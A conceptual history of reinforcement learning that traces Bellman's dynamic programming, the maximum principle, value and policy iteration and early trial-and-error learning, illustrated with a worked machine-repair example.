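# Reinforcement learning from dynamic programming to neural networks: a conceptual history

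## The problem of learning from delayed reward

Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, studies how a program or a robot can learn to act well when its only guidance is a number called the reward. A chess program might receive 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every move before the end. Nobody shows it good moves, so it has to try moves and work out from the results of whole games which ones to make again. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) distinguish the subject by two features, trial-and-error search and rewards that may come long after the actions that earned them. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto began working on the subject together at the University of Massachusetts in the late 1970s. In March 2025, the Association for Computing Machinery named them winners of the Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize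 of computing, for this work (ACM, 2025).

Most of the difficulty comes from the delay. A player who loses on move 60 may have made the fatal mistake on move 20 and played well ever since, but the reward of −1 arrives only at the end, and the player can't tell from it which move caused the loss. Deciding which earlier decisions deserve credit or blame is called the credit-assignment problem, and almost every method in this history is an attempt to solve it.

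### States, actions and rewards

The learner, usually called the agent, interacts with an environment in steps. At each step it observes the current state *s*, chooses an action *a*, receives a reward *r* and moves to a new state *s′*. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore give an imaginary run in their 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts in state 65, takes action 2, receives a reward of 7 and moves to state 15. It then takes action 1, receives a reward of −4 and returns to state 65. It takes action 2 again, but this time it receives 5 and moves to state 44. A learner has to expect that the same action in the same state can have different results. The survey assumes only that the probabilities of those results stay the same over time.

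Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. This usually includes a robot's motors and always includes the calculation of the reward. The reward defines the task, so an agent that could set its own reward would have no task left. For the same reason, the designer must choose carefully what to reward. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might learn to capture many and still lose the game.

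When the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. A single function *p*(*s′*, *r* | *s*, *a*) then describes the whole environment. Sutton and Barto prefer to treat this as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that affects the future. A photograph of a ball in flight doesn't meet this requirement because it leaves out the ball's speed, but two photographs taken in quick succession come much closer.

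An agent that knows the probabilities in *p* has a model. The classical theory of MDPs assumes a model is available and describes how to compute the best behaviour from it. Reinforcement learning also covers the case where the agent starts without a model and must learn from its own experience alone.

### A machine that wears out

The example here and in later sections is a very small MDP in which a workshop owns one machine that is either good or worn.

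| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | run | 10 | good or worn, each with probability ½ |
| worn | run | 2 | worn |
| worn | repair | −4 | good |

The table is the model, and the only real decision in it is what to do with a worn machine. An owner who considered only the next reward would never repair it, because 2 is better than −4. Whether this is a mistake depends on how much later rewards count.

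The usual way to count them is the return, the total reward from a given moment on, with each later reward shrunk by a further factor γ:

*G* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + γ³*r*₄ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and for the machine it is 0.8. A reward one step further off counts 80% as much, and a reward ten steps further off counts about 11% as much. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the discounted sum is finite even if the process never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 5 when γ is 0.8.

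Kaelbling and colleagues interpret the discount factor γ as an interest rate, the probability of living another step, or a mathematical trick to keep the sum of rewards finite. For the workshop, a γ of 0.8 could stand for interest of 25% per step, or for a one-in-five chance at every step that the business closes. All three interpretations lead to the same formula, but the value of γ is part of the problem's definition, because changing it can change which action is best. In a small environment they describe, the agent has three possible opening moves. With γ at 0.9, the moves are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is best. With γ at 0.2, the first is best, and an agent that maximized only its average reward in the very long run would take the third.

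### Policies and values

A policy, written π, is a rule that specifies the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action. "Never repair" and "repair whenever it is worn" are both policies for the machine. The value function of a policy, *V*(*s*), is the expected return if the agent starts in state *s* and follows the policy from then on. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected return if the agent starts in state *s*, takes action *a*, and then follows the policy. Under "never repair", a worn machine brings in 2 at every step forever, so its value is 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10.

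Rewards come directly from the environment, while values are predictions that the agent has to compute or estimate. Sutton and Barto call the central role of value estimation arguably the most important lesson from six decades of work on the subject. An agent that knew the true *Q* of every action under the best policy would not need to plan. It could take the action with the highest *Q*, which would already account for the rewards expected to follow. When the modern theory was new, Barto, Sutton and Watkins (1989) pointed out in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks* that a value function lets an agent immediately judge a decision whose consequences stretch far into the future. They also noted that a decision with a high immediate payoff may rule out a high payoff later, as in the case of the worn machine.

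Repairing the worn machine may be worthwhile despite the immediate loss of 4, as two steps of each plan show. With γ at 0.8, running the worn machine twice gives 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6, while repairing it and then running it gives −4 + 0.8 × 10 = 4. The repair is slightly ahead after two steps, and the owner has an even chance of still having a good machine. With γ at 0.2, the same sums come to 2.4 and −2, so the repair looks like the worse choice.

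Considering only two steps is not enough, though, because the repaired machine may wear out after a single run and need another repair. The values of a good machine and a worn one depend on each other, since a good machine wears out and a repair makes a worn one good again. The next section introduces Bellman's equation, which resolves this circular dependence.

### Evaluation and instruction

Most machine learning uses correct answers rather than reward. In supervised learning, someone supplies examples labelled with the right answers, such as photographs with the names of the animals in them, and the program adjusts itself until its answers match. Sutton and Barto call this feedback instructive, because it gives the correct response whatever the learner did. Reward is evaluative feedback, which depends entirely on the action the learner took and doesn't show whether another action would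 have done better. Instructive feedback would tell the owner of a worn machine to repair it. With evaluative feedback, the owner repairs the machine and receives a reward of −4, which by itself looks like a punishment even though the repair may have been the right decision.

Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a personal account of forty years in the field, compares the source of reward to a film critic. A critic can pan a film without knowing how to improve it, and could even do so from a friend's reaction, without having seen it. Similarly, an arm movement can be judged good or bad without any knowledge of the nerve signals that produced it. This is useful because, for many tasks, the correct action is unknown or impossible to specify for every state. However, the learner has to search for good actions. Barto adds that it must also remember which actions worked in which situations,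 so that it needs to search less as it gains experience.

Search creates a difficulty that pure supervised learning does not have. A learner that always takes the action that looks best so far gets no new information about the others, while one that keeps trying the others gives up reward. Sutton and Barto measured the effect on 2,000 randomly generated problems, each with a single state, ten actions and noisy rewards. Over 1,000 steps, a learner that always took the action with the best average so far levelled off at a reward of about 1 per step, where about 1.55 was possible. It found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its first samples of the best action had been disappointing and it never tried that action again. A learner that chose at random one time in ten did better in the long run, although it kept exploring and so could pick the best action at most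 91% of the time.

These problems involved no delay, since their single state led only to itself. In a full MDP, the learner faces the same dilemma in every state, and it may have to follow an experiment with many good moves before it can tell what the experiment was worth. Chris Watkins, the inventor of Q-learning, says in *Turing Award 2025* that reinforcement learning is in a sense only half an algorithm, with the control of exploration as the other half.

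### Neural networks

The machine has two states, so a table with two entries can hold its value function. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, which is too many for any table to hold, and a learner could visit only a tiny fraction of them. The learner therefore needs a formula with adjustable weights, so that what it learns about one state carries over to similar states. This is called function approximation, and the most important such formula in this history is the neural network.

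A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the units below it by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum *x* through an S-shaped curve such as 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). The layers between input and output, called hidden layers, used to be difficult to train because the examples specify the desired values of the output units but not those of the hidden units. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) gave the solution that became standard. A forward pass computes the network's outputs *y* for a given input. The error is *E* = ½Σ(*y* − *d*)², where *d* is the desired output. A backward pass then applies the chain rule layer by layer, from the output down, to find the slope ∂*E*/∂*w* for every weight *w*, which is how fast the error would grow if that weight increased. Each weight then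 moves a small distance against its slope, Δ*w* = −ε ∂*E*/∂*w*, and the process repeats.

In one demonstration, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on 100 of 104 facts about two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian. The network got the remaining four right. The inputs had a separate unit for each person and no information about age or nationality, yet some hidden units learned to represent a person's generation, nationality or branch of the family.

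This form of backpropagation requires instruction in the form of a desired output, the *d* in the error formula, but a reinforcement learner receives only rewards. To use a network, it must either build a substitute for *d* from those rewards or find another quantity whose slope it can follow. Barto's group had earlier used reward itself to train networks with several layers. In *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a Communications of the ACM interview with both prizewinners, Barto recalls being very excited about that work but concedes that backpropagation is much faster.

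### Three strands

Sutton and Barto divide the early history of the field into three strands. Trial-and-error learning came out of animal psychology and ran through some of the earliest work in artificial intelligence. Optimal control was the problem, studied by engineers and mathematicians, of controlling a system as well as possible over time. Richard Bellman and others approached it in the 1950s with value functions and dynamic programming, mostly without learning. Temporal-difference learning, which they describe as a smaller and less distinct strand, has a learner correct a prediction using a later prediction. By their account, the three came together in the late 1980s, and fully in 1989 with Watkins's Q-learning.

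Sutton and Barto took part in the history they describe, coming from the trial-and-error side, which they say they know best, and doing much of the work on temporal differences themselves. They acknowledge that the history was untidy. They learned only in 1981, while finishing their own system, that Ian Witten had published a temporal-difference rule several years earlier. They also credit Paul Werbos with arguing since 1977 that trial-and-error learning and dynamic programming belonged together.

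Watkins has his own account of how the strands came together. He read a 1983 paper by Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson on balancing a pole and admired it, but could not see what theory explained why the method worked. He found the theory in a 1962 textbook on dynamic programming. The book assumed complete knowledge of the MDP, and Watkins asked what a small animal living inside one could learn if it saw only one state at a time. His 1989 thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, therefore treats the MDP as a general model of an animal's choices. His account is largely consistent with Barto and Sutton's, though each side is generous in crediting the other. Watkins writes that Barto and Sutton started the field, while they date the full union of its parts to his work.

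Sutton and Barto are not sure why it took thirty years to connect dynamic programming with learning, but they attribute the delay mainly to the separation between the disciplines and their different goals. They suggest that the way people saw dynamic programming may also have contributed. It seemed to require an accurate model in advance, and its simplest form works backwards in time, whereas a learner has to go forwards.

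## Optimal control and Bellman's dynamic programming, 1949 to 1962

Richard Bellman found a general way to solve circular problems like the workshop's in the early 1950s, though he did not set out to study learning. He was a Stanford mathematician who hoped to work on number theory, and he spent his summers at the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, California, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. In the summer of 1949 he asked a colleague there, Ed Paxson, what RAND was interested in. Paxson suggested multistage decision processes, in which someone makes a series of decisions and each one changes the situation for the next. Dreyfus's *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* (2002) reprints Bellman's account of these years from his autobiography. According to INFORMS's *Brief Biography*, RAND offered him a full-time post in 1952, and he suspended his teaching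 career to take it.

### The best path from one starting point

Mathematicians already had a tool for some of these problems, the calculus of variations. It finds the curve that makes a quantity largest or smallest, whereas ordinary calculus finds a number. In June 1696 Johann Bernoulli posed its most famous problem, which was to find the curve along which a body slides in the least time between two given points in a vertical plane, from the upper to the lower. The answer is a cycloid, the curve traced by a point on the rim of a rolling wheel. A straight line is shorter but slower, because a steeper start gives the body more speed early on. The control theorists Sussmann and Willems, in their 1997 history, count six solvers, including Newton and Leibniz.

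Euler and Lagrange later found a method for the general case. Suppose the cost of a curve *q*(*t*) is the integral over time of some quantity *L*, which depends on the position *q*, its rate of change *q̇* and the time *t*. If the curve is the best one, no small change to it can lower the cost. Working out the effect of a small change gives the Euler–Lagrange equation,

d/d*t* (∂*L*/∂*q̇*) = ∂*L*/∂*q*,

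which the best curve must satisfy at every moment. The solution is a single path from one given start to one given end. A pilot whom the wind has pushed off that path has to solve the problem again from the new position.

At RAND, Bellman and his colleagues Irving Glicksberg and Oliver Gross applied this method to control problems. They found that very simple problems took great ingenuity, and that a small change in a problem could change its solution completely. Much of the trouble came from constraints, such as the limit on how much a firm can invest or how far a rudder can turn. The Euler–Lagrange argument compares the best curve with its neighbours on both sides, but where a quantity has reached its limit, the constraint rules out the neighbours on one side, and an inequality replaces the equation. The solver then has to work out which stretches of the path run along the limit and where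 each begins and ends.

After dozens of such problems and hundreds of pages of calculation, Bellman decided that there would never be a uniform way to solve them with formulas. Solving them numerically was no easier. Pesch and Plail (2012), in *The Cold War and the Maximum Principle of Optimal Control*, credit Bellman with pointing out that the method leads to nonlinear equations with one condition at the start of the path and another at its end, which nobody could solve at the time. Anyone who guesses the initial direction can check the guess only at the end of the path.

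### From a path to a policy

A problem about gold mining had meanwhile shown Bellman another kind of answer. The owner of two mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, has one delicate machine. Used in Anaconda, it extracts a fraction *r* of the remaining gold with probability *p*, and otherwise it extracts nothing and breaks beyond repair. In Bonanza the fraction is *s* and the probability *q*. Where should the owner use the machine next? If *f*(*x*, *y*) is the most gold the owner can expect when the mines hold *x* and *y*, then

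*f*(*x*, *y*) = max { *p*[*rx* + *f*((1 − *r*)*x*, *y*)], *q*[*sy* + *f*(*x*, (1 − *s*)*y*)] }.

The first expression is for Anaconda and the second for Bonanza. Finding a formula for *f* is awkward, but the best decision follows a short rule. The better mine to dig next is the one with the higher ratio of gold expected from that dig to the probability of breaking the machine.

Suppose both mines hold 100 units, Anaconda yields 10% with probability 0.9 and Bonanza yields 30% with probability 0.6. The expected yield of the next dig is 9 units at Anaconda and 18 at Bonanza, but the ratios of expected yield to the chance of losing the machine are 9/0.1 = 90 and 18/0.4 = 45, so the owner should start with Anaconda. Digging at Anaconda first gives an expected 9 + 0.9 × 18 = 25.2 units over the two digs, while the reverse order gives 18 + 0.6 × 9 = 23.4. Both orders leave the same gold in the ground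 and the same chance of a working machine. Bellman recalled being intrigued because he had never seen an equation whose solution was easiest to express as an action. Samuel Karlin and Harold Shapiro, who worked on the problem with him, found a more complicated process in which the simple ratio rule fails.

Bellman built a general theory on this idea. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, a lecture to the American Mathematical Society in September 1953 that was printed the next year, he objected that the classical approach demanded too much information, because it treated a solution as a complete list of decisions and searched through all possible lists. To act, one only needs to know what to do in the current state, so he looked instead for a policy, a rule that gives a decision for each state. A fixed list is also a poor solution when chance plays a part. The owner of the worn machine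 can't sensibly write "repair at step 4" in advance, because the machine may be in good condition at that step.

To find the best policy, Bellman relied on what he called the principle of optimality. Under an optimal policy, whatever the starting state and first decision, the remaining decisions must form an optimal policy for the state that results. Otherwise, replacing them with better ones would improve the whole policy. Gross complained that the principle was not rigorous. Bellman replied that it wasn't even precise, and that a good principle should guide the intuition.

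The equation follows in a few steps. Let *V*ₙ(*s*) be the highest expected return from state *s* with *n* decisions left. The decision maker takes an action *a*, receives a reward *r* and arrives in a state *s′* with *n* − 1 decisions left. By the principle, those decisions must be the best ones for *s′*, so they are worth *V*ₙ₋₁(*s′*). Only the present action remains to be chosen, and the best choice gives

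*V*ₙ(*s*) = max over *a* of the expected value of [*r* + *V*ₙ₋₁(*s′*)].

Bellman's simplest version in 1954 had no rewards along the way, only a payoff at the end, and no chance. He wrote it as *f*ₙ(*p*) = max *f*ₙ₋₁(*T*ₖ(*p*)), where *T*ₖ(*p*) is the state to which decision *k* leads from state *p* and the maximum is over *k*. If the process has no end and later rewards shrink by the discount factor γ, the number of remaining decisions no longer matters and the subscripts disappear:

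*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of Σ *p*(*s′*, *r* | *s*, *a*) [*r* + γ*V*(*s′*)],

where the sum runs over all possible next states and rewards. This is the Bellman equation in the form that reinforcement learning uses.

Bellman's recursion can require far less work than checking every sequence of choices. With 20 decisions and ten choices for each, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. If the process has 1,000 states, the recursion needs only 20 × 1,000 × 10 = 200,000 comparisons, because it finds the best continuation from each state once at each stage and uses it for every history that leads there.

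### Continuous time

Bellman had developed dynamic programming for decisions under uncertainty, and he was slow to apply it to the control problems that the calculus of variations had failed to solve. He later wrote that he should have seen the connection several years earlier. He eventually realized that a control engineer also wants a policy, which specifies what to do given the current region of the state space and the time left. Engineers already knew this idea as feedback control.

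Let a state *x* change at the rate *G*(*x*, *v*) under a control *v*, and let *F*(*x*, *v*) be the rate at which reward comes in. Write *f*(*c*, *T*) for the best total from state *c* with time *T* left. Over a very short time *S*, the controller earns about *F*(*c*, *v*)*S* and the state moves to about *c* + *G*(*c*, *v*)*S*, so the principle of optimality gives

*f*(*c*, *T* + *S*) ≈ max over *v* of [*F*(*c*, *v*)*S* + *f*(*c* + *G*(*c*, *v*)*S*, *T*)].

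For small *S*, the left side is about *f* + *S* ∂*f*/∂*T*, and the last term on the right is about *f* + *G S* ∂*f*/∂*c*. Cancelling *f* and dividing by *S* leaves

∂*f*/∂*T* = max over *v* of [*F*(*c*, *v*) + *G*(*c*, *v*) ∂*f*/∂*c*].

Mathematicians now call this the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, because William Rowan Hamilton and Carl Jacobi had used an equation of the same form in nineteenth-century mechanics. A constraint on the control barely changes the equation. If *v* must lie between 0 and *c*, the maximum is taken over that range instead of all numbers. Without constraints, Bellman could recover the old Euler equation from it. His derivation was openly informal, since it assumed that the maximum exists and that *f* has the necessary derivatives. He left out continuous-time random processes because their conceptual difficulties were unresolved.

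Mathematicians in Moscow solved the problem of constraints differently. Lev Pontryagin, a leading topologist, turned to applied mathematics around 1952, partly under pressure from his institute and its Communist Party organization. In 1955 his group met air force officers who wanted to know how one aircraft could intercept another in the least time. Pesch and Plail report that he made the first breakthrough "during three sleepless nights". He published the maximum principle in 1956 with Vladimir Boltyanskii and Revaz Gamkrelidze.

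Suppose each component *x*ᵢ of the state changes at the rate *f*ᵢ(*x*, *u*), where *u* is the control. The method pairs each *x*ᵢ with a new variable ψᵢ and forms the sum

*H*(*x*, ψ, *u*) = ψ₁*f*₁(*x*, *u*) + ψ₂*f*₂(*x*, *u*) + …

The variables ψᵢ change at the rate −∂*H*/∂*x*ᵢ. At each moment along an optimal path, the control must maximize *H*. Sussmann and Willems point out that this condition contains no derivative with respect to *u*, so the permitted controls can form any set, including one with hard limits.

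A weight on a spring shows how it works. The weight's position obeys *ẍ* + *x* = *u*, the controller can push with a force *u* between −1 and 1, and the weight must come to rest at the centre as soon as possible. The force enters *H* only in the term ψ₂*u*, which is largest when *u* = 1 if ψ₂ is positive and when *u* = −1 if ψ₂ is negative. The best controller therefore always pushes with full force, and the only question is when it should reverse. In this case the solution amounts to a policy, because a curve divides all combinations of position and velocity into two regions and the controller pushes in opposite directions on the two sides.

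Usually, though, the maximum principle finds one path from one starting point. In a problem with a running reward, it maximizes *F* + ψ*G*, which matches the bracket in the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation if ψ is ∂*f*/∂*c*, the slope of the value function. Following that slope along a single path takes far less computation than finding *f* everywhere, but it gives a weaker guarantee. Gamkrelidze proved that the principle's condition is necessary and sufficient for linear problems, but Boltyanskii showed in 1958 that in general it is only necessary, so a path can satisfy it without being the best. Reinforcement learning grew from Bellman's equation because chance may carry an agent to any state, and the agent needs to know what to do there.

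### Who was first

Several people had parts of this before Bellman. Pesch (2012), in *Carathéodory on the Road to the Maximum Principle*, traces the principle of optimality to Jacob Bernoulli. In his 1697 solution of the sliding problem, Jacob argued that every piece of the quickest curve must itself be quickest for a body that has already fallen to the start of that piece, since replacing it with a quicker piece would make the whole curve quicker.

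Pesch's main case is for Constantin Carathéodory, a Greek mathematician who taught in Munich. In a book of 1935, Carathéodory looked for two functions, *S*(*t*, *x*) and ψ(*t*, *x*), where ψ gives a direction of travel at every point (it is unrelated to Pontryagin's variables). He required that the expression *L* − *S*ₜ − *S*ₓ*x′*, in which subscripts mark derivatives, reach its minimum over all directions *x′* at *x′* = ψ(*t*, *x*), and that this minimum be zero. Rearranged, the condition is

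*S*ₜ = min over *x′* of [*L*(*t*, *x*, *x′*) − *S*ₓ*x′*],

which is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation for a problem of minimizing cost. *S* is in effect a value function and ψ a policy. Equivalent equations appear in a paper he published in 1926, almost thirty years before Bellman's. Wendell Fleming, who knew Bellman at RAND, thought that both dynamic programming and the principle of optimality were implicit in this work and that Bellman had overlooked it.

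Carathéodory's priority is hard to dispute for smooth problems without chance. But he used the equation to prove that certain curves were minimal, while Bellman applied the same reasoning to random outcomes, discrete stages and hard limits on the controls, and later to computation. Most of what reinforcement learning took from Bellman comes from this extension.

There was also a dispute at RAND, where Rufus Isaacs studied pursuit and other games. Isaacs had a principle similar to Bellman's, which he called the tenet of transition. After a seminar in the early 1950s, he remarked that his methods could also solve the problem Bellman had just presented. Bellman disagreed, and both men repeated their claims a few times. Isaacs ended the argument with a line from Lewis Carroll's *The Hunting of the Snark*: "If the Bellman says it three times, it must be true." Fleming guessed that the two men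 had made the discovery independently.

### The name

Bellman wrote that he chose the name "dynamic programming" in the autumn of 1950 to hide the fact that he was doing mathematics. The Air Force funded RAND, where he worked, and he said that Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, had a pathological hatred of the word "research" and presumably liked "mathematical" even less. Bellman used "programming" instead of "planning" and added "dynamic" because he thought that word could not be used as an insult and that even a congressman would not object to the resulting name.

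Charles E. Wilson can't have been the reason for the name, because it was in print before he became secretary of defense. The bibliography of Bellman's 1954 lecture lists his 1952 paper "On the theory of dynamic programming". Wilson was president of General Motors until Eisenhower chose him for the post, and the U.S. Department of Defense's official biography, *Charles E. Wilson*, gives his term as January 28, 1953, to October 8, 1957. Bellman was writing some thirty years after the events and may have moved a later frustration back to 1950.

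The control theorist Tamer Başar gave a rival explanation for the name in a 2006 speech, which is on the American Automatic Control Council's *Richard E. Bellman Control Heritage Award* page. He had heard that Bellman wanted to upstage his RAND colleague George Dantzig, the creator of linear programming, by replacing "linear" with "dynamic". Başar said his source was Harold Kushner, who had heard it from Bellman in conversation and had the office next to Bellman's at RAND in the summer of 1965. This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with the dates.

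### The Markovian decision process

Bellman's early examples came from mining, investment and gambling, but the formulation that reinforcement learning later adopted came from industrial maintenance. In *Notes in the Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1955) examined when to replace equipment. In March 1957, Stuart Dreyfus wrote a RAND note on a similar industrial problem, and the next month Bellman (1957) generalized it in *A Markovian Decision Process*.

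The paper describes a machine that makes the same item over and over and can fail in *k* different ways. Each kind of failure has a probability that depends on how many items the machine has made since someone last checked for it. The state is therefore a list of *k* counts. At each stage, the operator can carry on, inspect some parts, or replace them without looking. Once all the permitted states have numbers, every such problem takes the form

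*f*ₙ(*i*) = max over *q* of [*b*ᵢ(*q*) + Σ *a*ᵢⱼ(*q*) *f*ₙ₋₁(*j*)],

where *q* is the decision, *b*ᵢ(*q*) is its immediate reward in state *i*, *a*ᵢⱼ(*q*) is the probability that it leads to state *j*, and the sum is over *j*.

There is no discount factor here, so the total grows without limit as *n* increases. Bellman proved that if every decision can lead from any state to any other with at least some fixed positive probability, *f*ₙ(*i*) is approximately *nr* for large *n*, with the same *r* for every starting state. The workshop example does not meet this condition, because a repair never leaves the machine worn, but its total also approaches a steady rate of growth. Without discounting, the successive totals for a good machine are 10, 16, 21, 26.5 and 31.75, and the increase per step settles at 16/3, or about 5.33. An owner who always repairs has a good machine two-thirds of the time,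 so the average per step is ⅔ × 10 − ⅓ × 4, which is also 16/3.

Lloyd Shapley, another mathematician with ties to RAND, had published a more general model in 1953. In *Stochastic Games*, two players with opposite interests choose moves at the same time, and their choices determine a payment and the probabilities of the next position. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2018), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, describe Shapley's model as the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley assumed that play has some chance of stopping at every step, which keeps the expected total payment finite, as a discount factor does. He proved that the values of the positions are the unique solution of an equation like Bellman's, with the value of a small two-player game in place of the maximum. He also proved that each player has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current position. If the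 second player has only one possible move in every position, the game becomes a discounted MDP. Bellman cited Shapley's paper in his 1954 lecture, but only in a discussion of games.

### Value iteration

The Bellman equation for the workshop is a pair of equations. With γ at 0.8, they are

*V*(good) = 10 + 0.8 × [½*V*(good) + ½*V*(worn)]

*V*(worn) = the larger of 2 + 0.8*V*(worn) and −4 + 0.8*V*(good)

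The maximum in the second line prevents an owner from simply solving them as two linear equations. Bellman's general remedy was successive approximation. Start with any guess for the values, put it into the right-hand sides, take the results as the new guess, and repeat. This is value iteration, and each round is a sweep. Starting from zero for both states gives these results:

| Sweep | Good | Worn, if run | Worn, if repaired | Worn, best |
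|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | −4 | 2 |
| 2 | 14.8 | 3.6 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 17.52 | 5.2 | 7.84 | 7.84 |
| 4 | 20.14 | 8.27 | 10.02 | 10.02 |
| limit | 30 | 18 | 20 | 20 |

After *n* sweeps, the numbers are the best returns for an owner with *n* steps left. Repairing a worn machine is the better choice whenever two or more steps are left, and it remains so at the final values of 30 and 20. Value iteration therefore finds the right decision in its second sweep, when both values are still less than half their final size. An agent can act perfectly on quite inaccurate values if it ranks the actions correctly.

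The method converges because of the discount factor. Suppose the current guesses are wrong by at most *e*. The next sweep averages them over the possible next states, which can't increase the largest error, and then multiplies them by 0.8. Taking the better of two actions can't increase it either. The new guesses are therefore wrong by at most 0.8*e*. In the table, the largest error starts at 30 and falls to 20, 16, 12.48 and 9.98. After 36 sweeps it must be below 0.01. The same argument shows that the equation has only one solution. If there were two, a sweep would bring them closer together, but by definition a sweep leaves a solution unchanged.

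Solving the equations for other discount factors shows that repair is worth its cost if γ is above 6/11, or about 0.545. Below that, the owner should leave the machine worn, as in the earlier calculation with γ at 0.2.

### Policy iteration

In the 1954 lecture, Bellman noted that a decision maker cares more about the policy than the value function, so it may be wiser to improve a policy directly. He called this "approximation in policy space". Ronald Howard developed the idea into the standard algorithm, policy iteration, in his 1960 book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes*.

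Howard's method alternates between two steps. The first computes the exact values of the current policy. Because the policy is fixed, there is no maximum to take, so the equations are linear and easier to solve than the Bellman equation. The second step checks, in every state, whether some other action would do better if the agent took it once and then returned to the current policy. If so, the method changes the policy in that state.

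The method starts with a policy of always running the machine, under which a worn machine is worth 10, as before. The value of a good one is *V* = 10 + 0.4*V* + 0.4 × 10, so *V* is about 23.3. Repairing a worn machine once and then following the old policy is worth −4 + 0.8 × 23.3, or about 14.7. This is more than 10, so the policy changes to repairing worn machines. Under the new policy, a good machine is worth exactly 30 and a worn one exactly 20. Running a worn machine once and then following this policy would give only 18, so the method stops.

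If taking the new action once is an improvement, then taking it again at each later opportunity is also an improvement, so the new policy is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. The method therefore never returns to an earlier policy, and because a finite problem has only finitely many policies, it must stop. When it stops, no action in any state is better than the current one, so the values satisfy the Bellman equation and the policy is optimal.

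Bellman's own illustration in 1954 was closer to value iteration. He computed the exact value of an initial policy and then applied ordinary sweeps, without fully evaluating any later policy. For the workshop, this gives (23.3, 10), then (23.3, 14.7), then (25.2, 14.7). The values keep rising towards (30, 20) but never reach it in a finite number of sweeps. Bellman valued the method because the estimates never go down. Howard's version evaluates the new policy exactly and so reaches (30, 20) in one step.

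Policy iteration is this fast because it is equivalent to a version of Newton's method applied to the Bellman equation, as *On the Convergence of Policy Iteration in Stationary Dynamic Programming* proves. Newton's method solves a difficult equation by replacing a curve with its tangent line, solving for the line, and repeating from the solution. In policy iteration, the linear equations of the current policy serve as the tangent. The equivalence also explains why the natural form of policy iteration has trouble converging in games like Shapley's. With one decision maker, the right-hand side of the Bellman equation is a maximum of linear expressions, so it always curves the same way, which suits Newton's method. In these games, one player maximizes while the other minimizes, so the curvature can go either way. According to *Distributed Asynchronous Policy Iteration for Sequential Zero-Sum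 Games and Minimax Control* (2021), researchers have known about this problem since 1969.

Neither policy iteration nor value iteration always takes less computation. Policy iteration evaluates each policy exactly by solving a system of linear equations, one per state, while value iteration needs only simple arithmetic in each sweep but may take many sweeps.

### The curse of dimensionality

Both methods compute a number for every state, and the number of states grows very fast as a problem gets larger. If the workshop has several machines but only one repair crew, the owner has to consider the machines together. Each machine is either good or worn, so adding one doubles the number of states. Ten machines have 1,024 states and 20 have about a million, which is still manageable. With 40 machines there are about 1.1 trillion, and a computer that updated a million states per second would need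 almost 13 days for one sweep. With 67 machines there are about 1.5 × 10²⁰, roughly as many as in backgammon, and a sweep would take more than four million years.

Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality, since each additional state variable is another dimension. If each count in his 1957 factory machine example runs from 0 to 99, a machine with two kinds of failure has 10,000 states, and one with six has a trillion. In the 1954 lecture he had complained of "excessive dimensionality" in the classical approach, which searched through whole sequences of decisions. Dynamic programming removed the dependence on the length of the sequence but not on the size of the state.

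### Why it did not look like learning

In 1951 Bellman and two RAND colleagues, Hal Shapiro and Ted Harris, wrote a long, unpublished paper on an equation that came from learning processes. His 1954 lecture ends by mentioning the difficult mathematics of such processes. But he did not present dynamic programming as a way for a machine to learn, and his own examples show the two obstacles that Sutton and Barto name, the need for a model and the backward calculation.

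The factory operator of 1957 must know the probability of each kind of failure after any number of items before calculating. In his autobiography, Bellman described the theory as dealing with random variables whose probability distributions are known. He thought its assumptions failed for society's important problems because nobody understood the consequences of decisions well enough. Similarly, a new owner who had never seen the workshop's table could not write either of the workshop's equations.

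The backward order is clearest in a process with a fixed end, where the calculation starts from the last decision. Even without a fixed end, a sweep updates every state, including those the agent may never visit. In the *Dynamic Programming* chapter of their textbook, Sutton and Barto say the classical algorithms are of limited use for reinforcement learning, partly because they require heavy computation. But they also describe the field's later methods as attempts to achieve much the same effect with less computation and without a perfect model.

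In hindsight, the backward order was a smaller obstacle than the need to average over all possible outcomes. Value iteration can start from any guess, and each update uses only the immediate reward and the values of the states one step ahead. An agent moving forwards sees only one reward and one next state at each step, while the Bellman equation averages over all the possible ones. Watkins later approached the problem from the perspective of such an agent, using Bellman and Dreyfus's 1962 textbook on applied dynamic programming.

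## Machines that learned by trial and error, 1948 to 1977

While Bellman was working out how to make the best decisions with known probabilities, other people were building machines that learned only from success and failure. They started from a principle of animal psychology that Edward Thorndike proposed in 1911 and called the law of effect. When an animal's response to a situation brings satisfaction, the response becomes more firmly connected with that situation, so the animal is more likely to repeat it when the situation returns. Responses that bring discomfort become less likely, and stronger satisfaction or discomfort has a larger effect. Psychologists have argued about the law ever since, and Thorndike revised it because reward and punishment turned out to work differently. He also described such learning as "selecting and connecting", meaning that the animal selects among actions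 by trying them and connects the good ones with the situations in which they worked.

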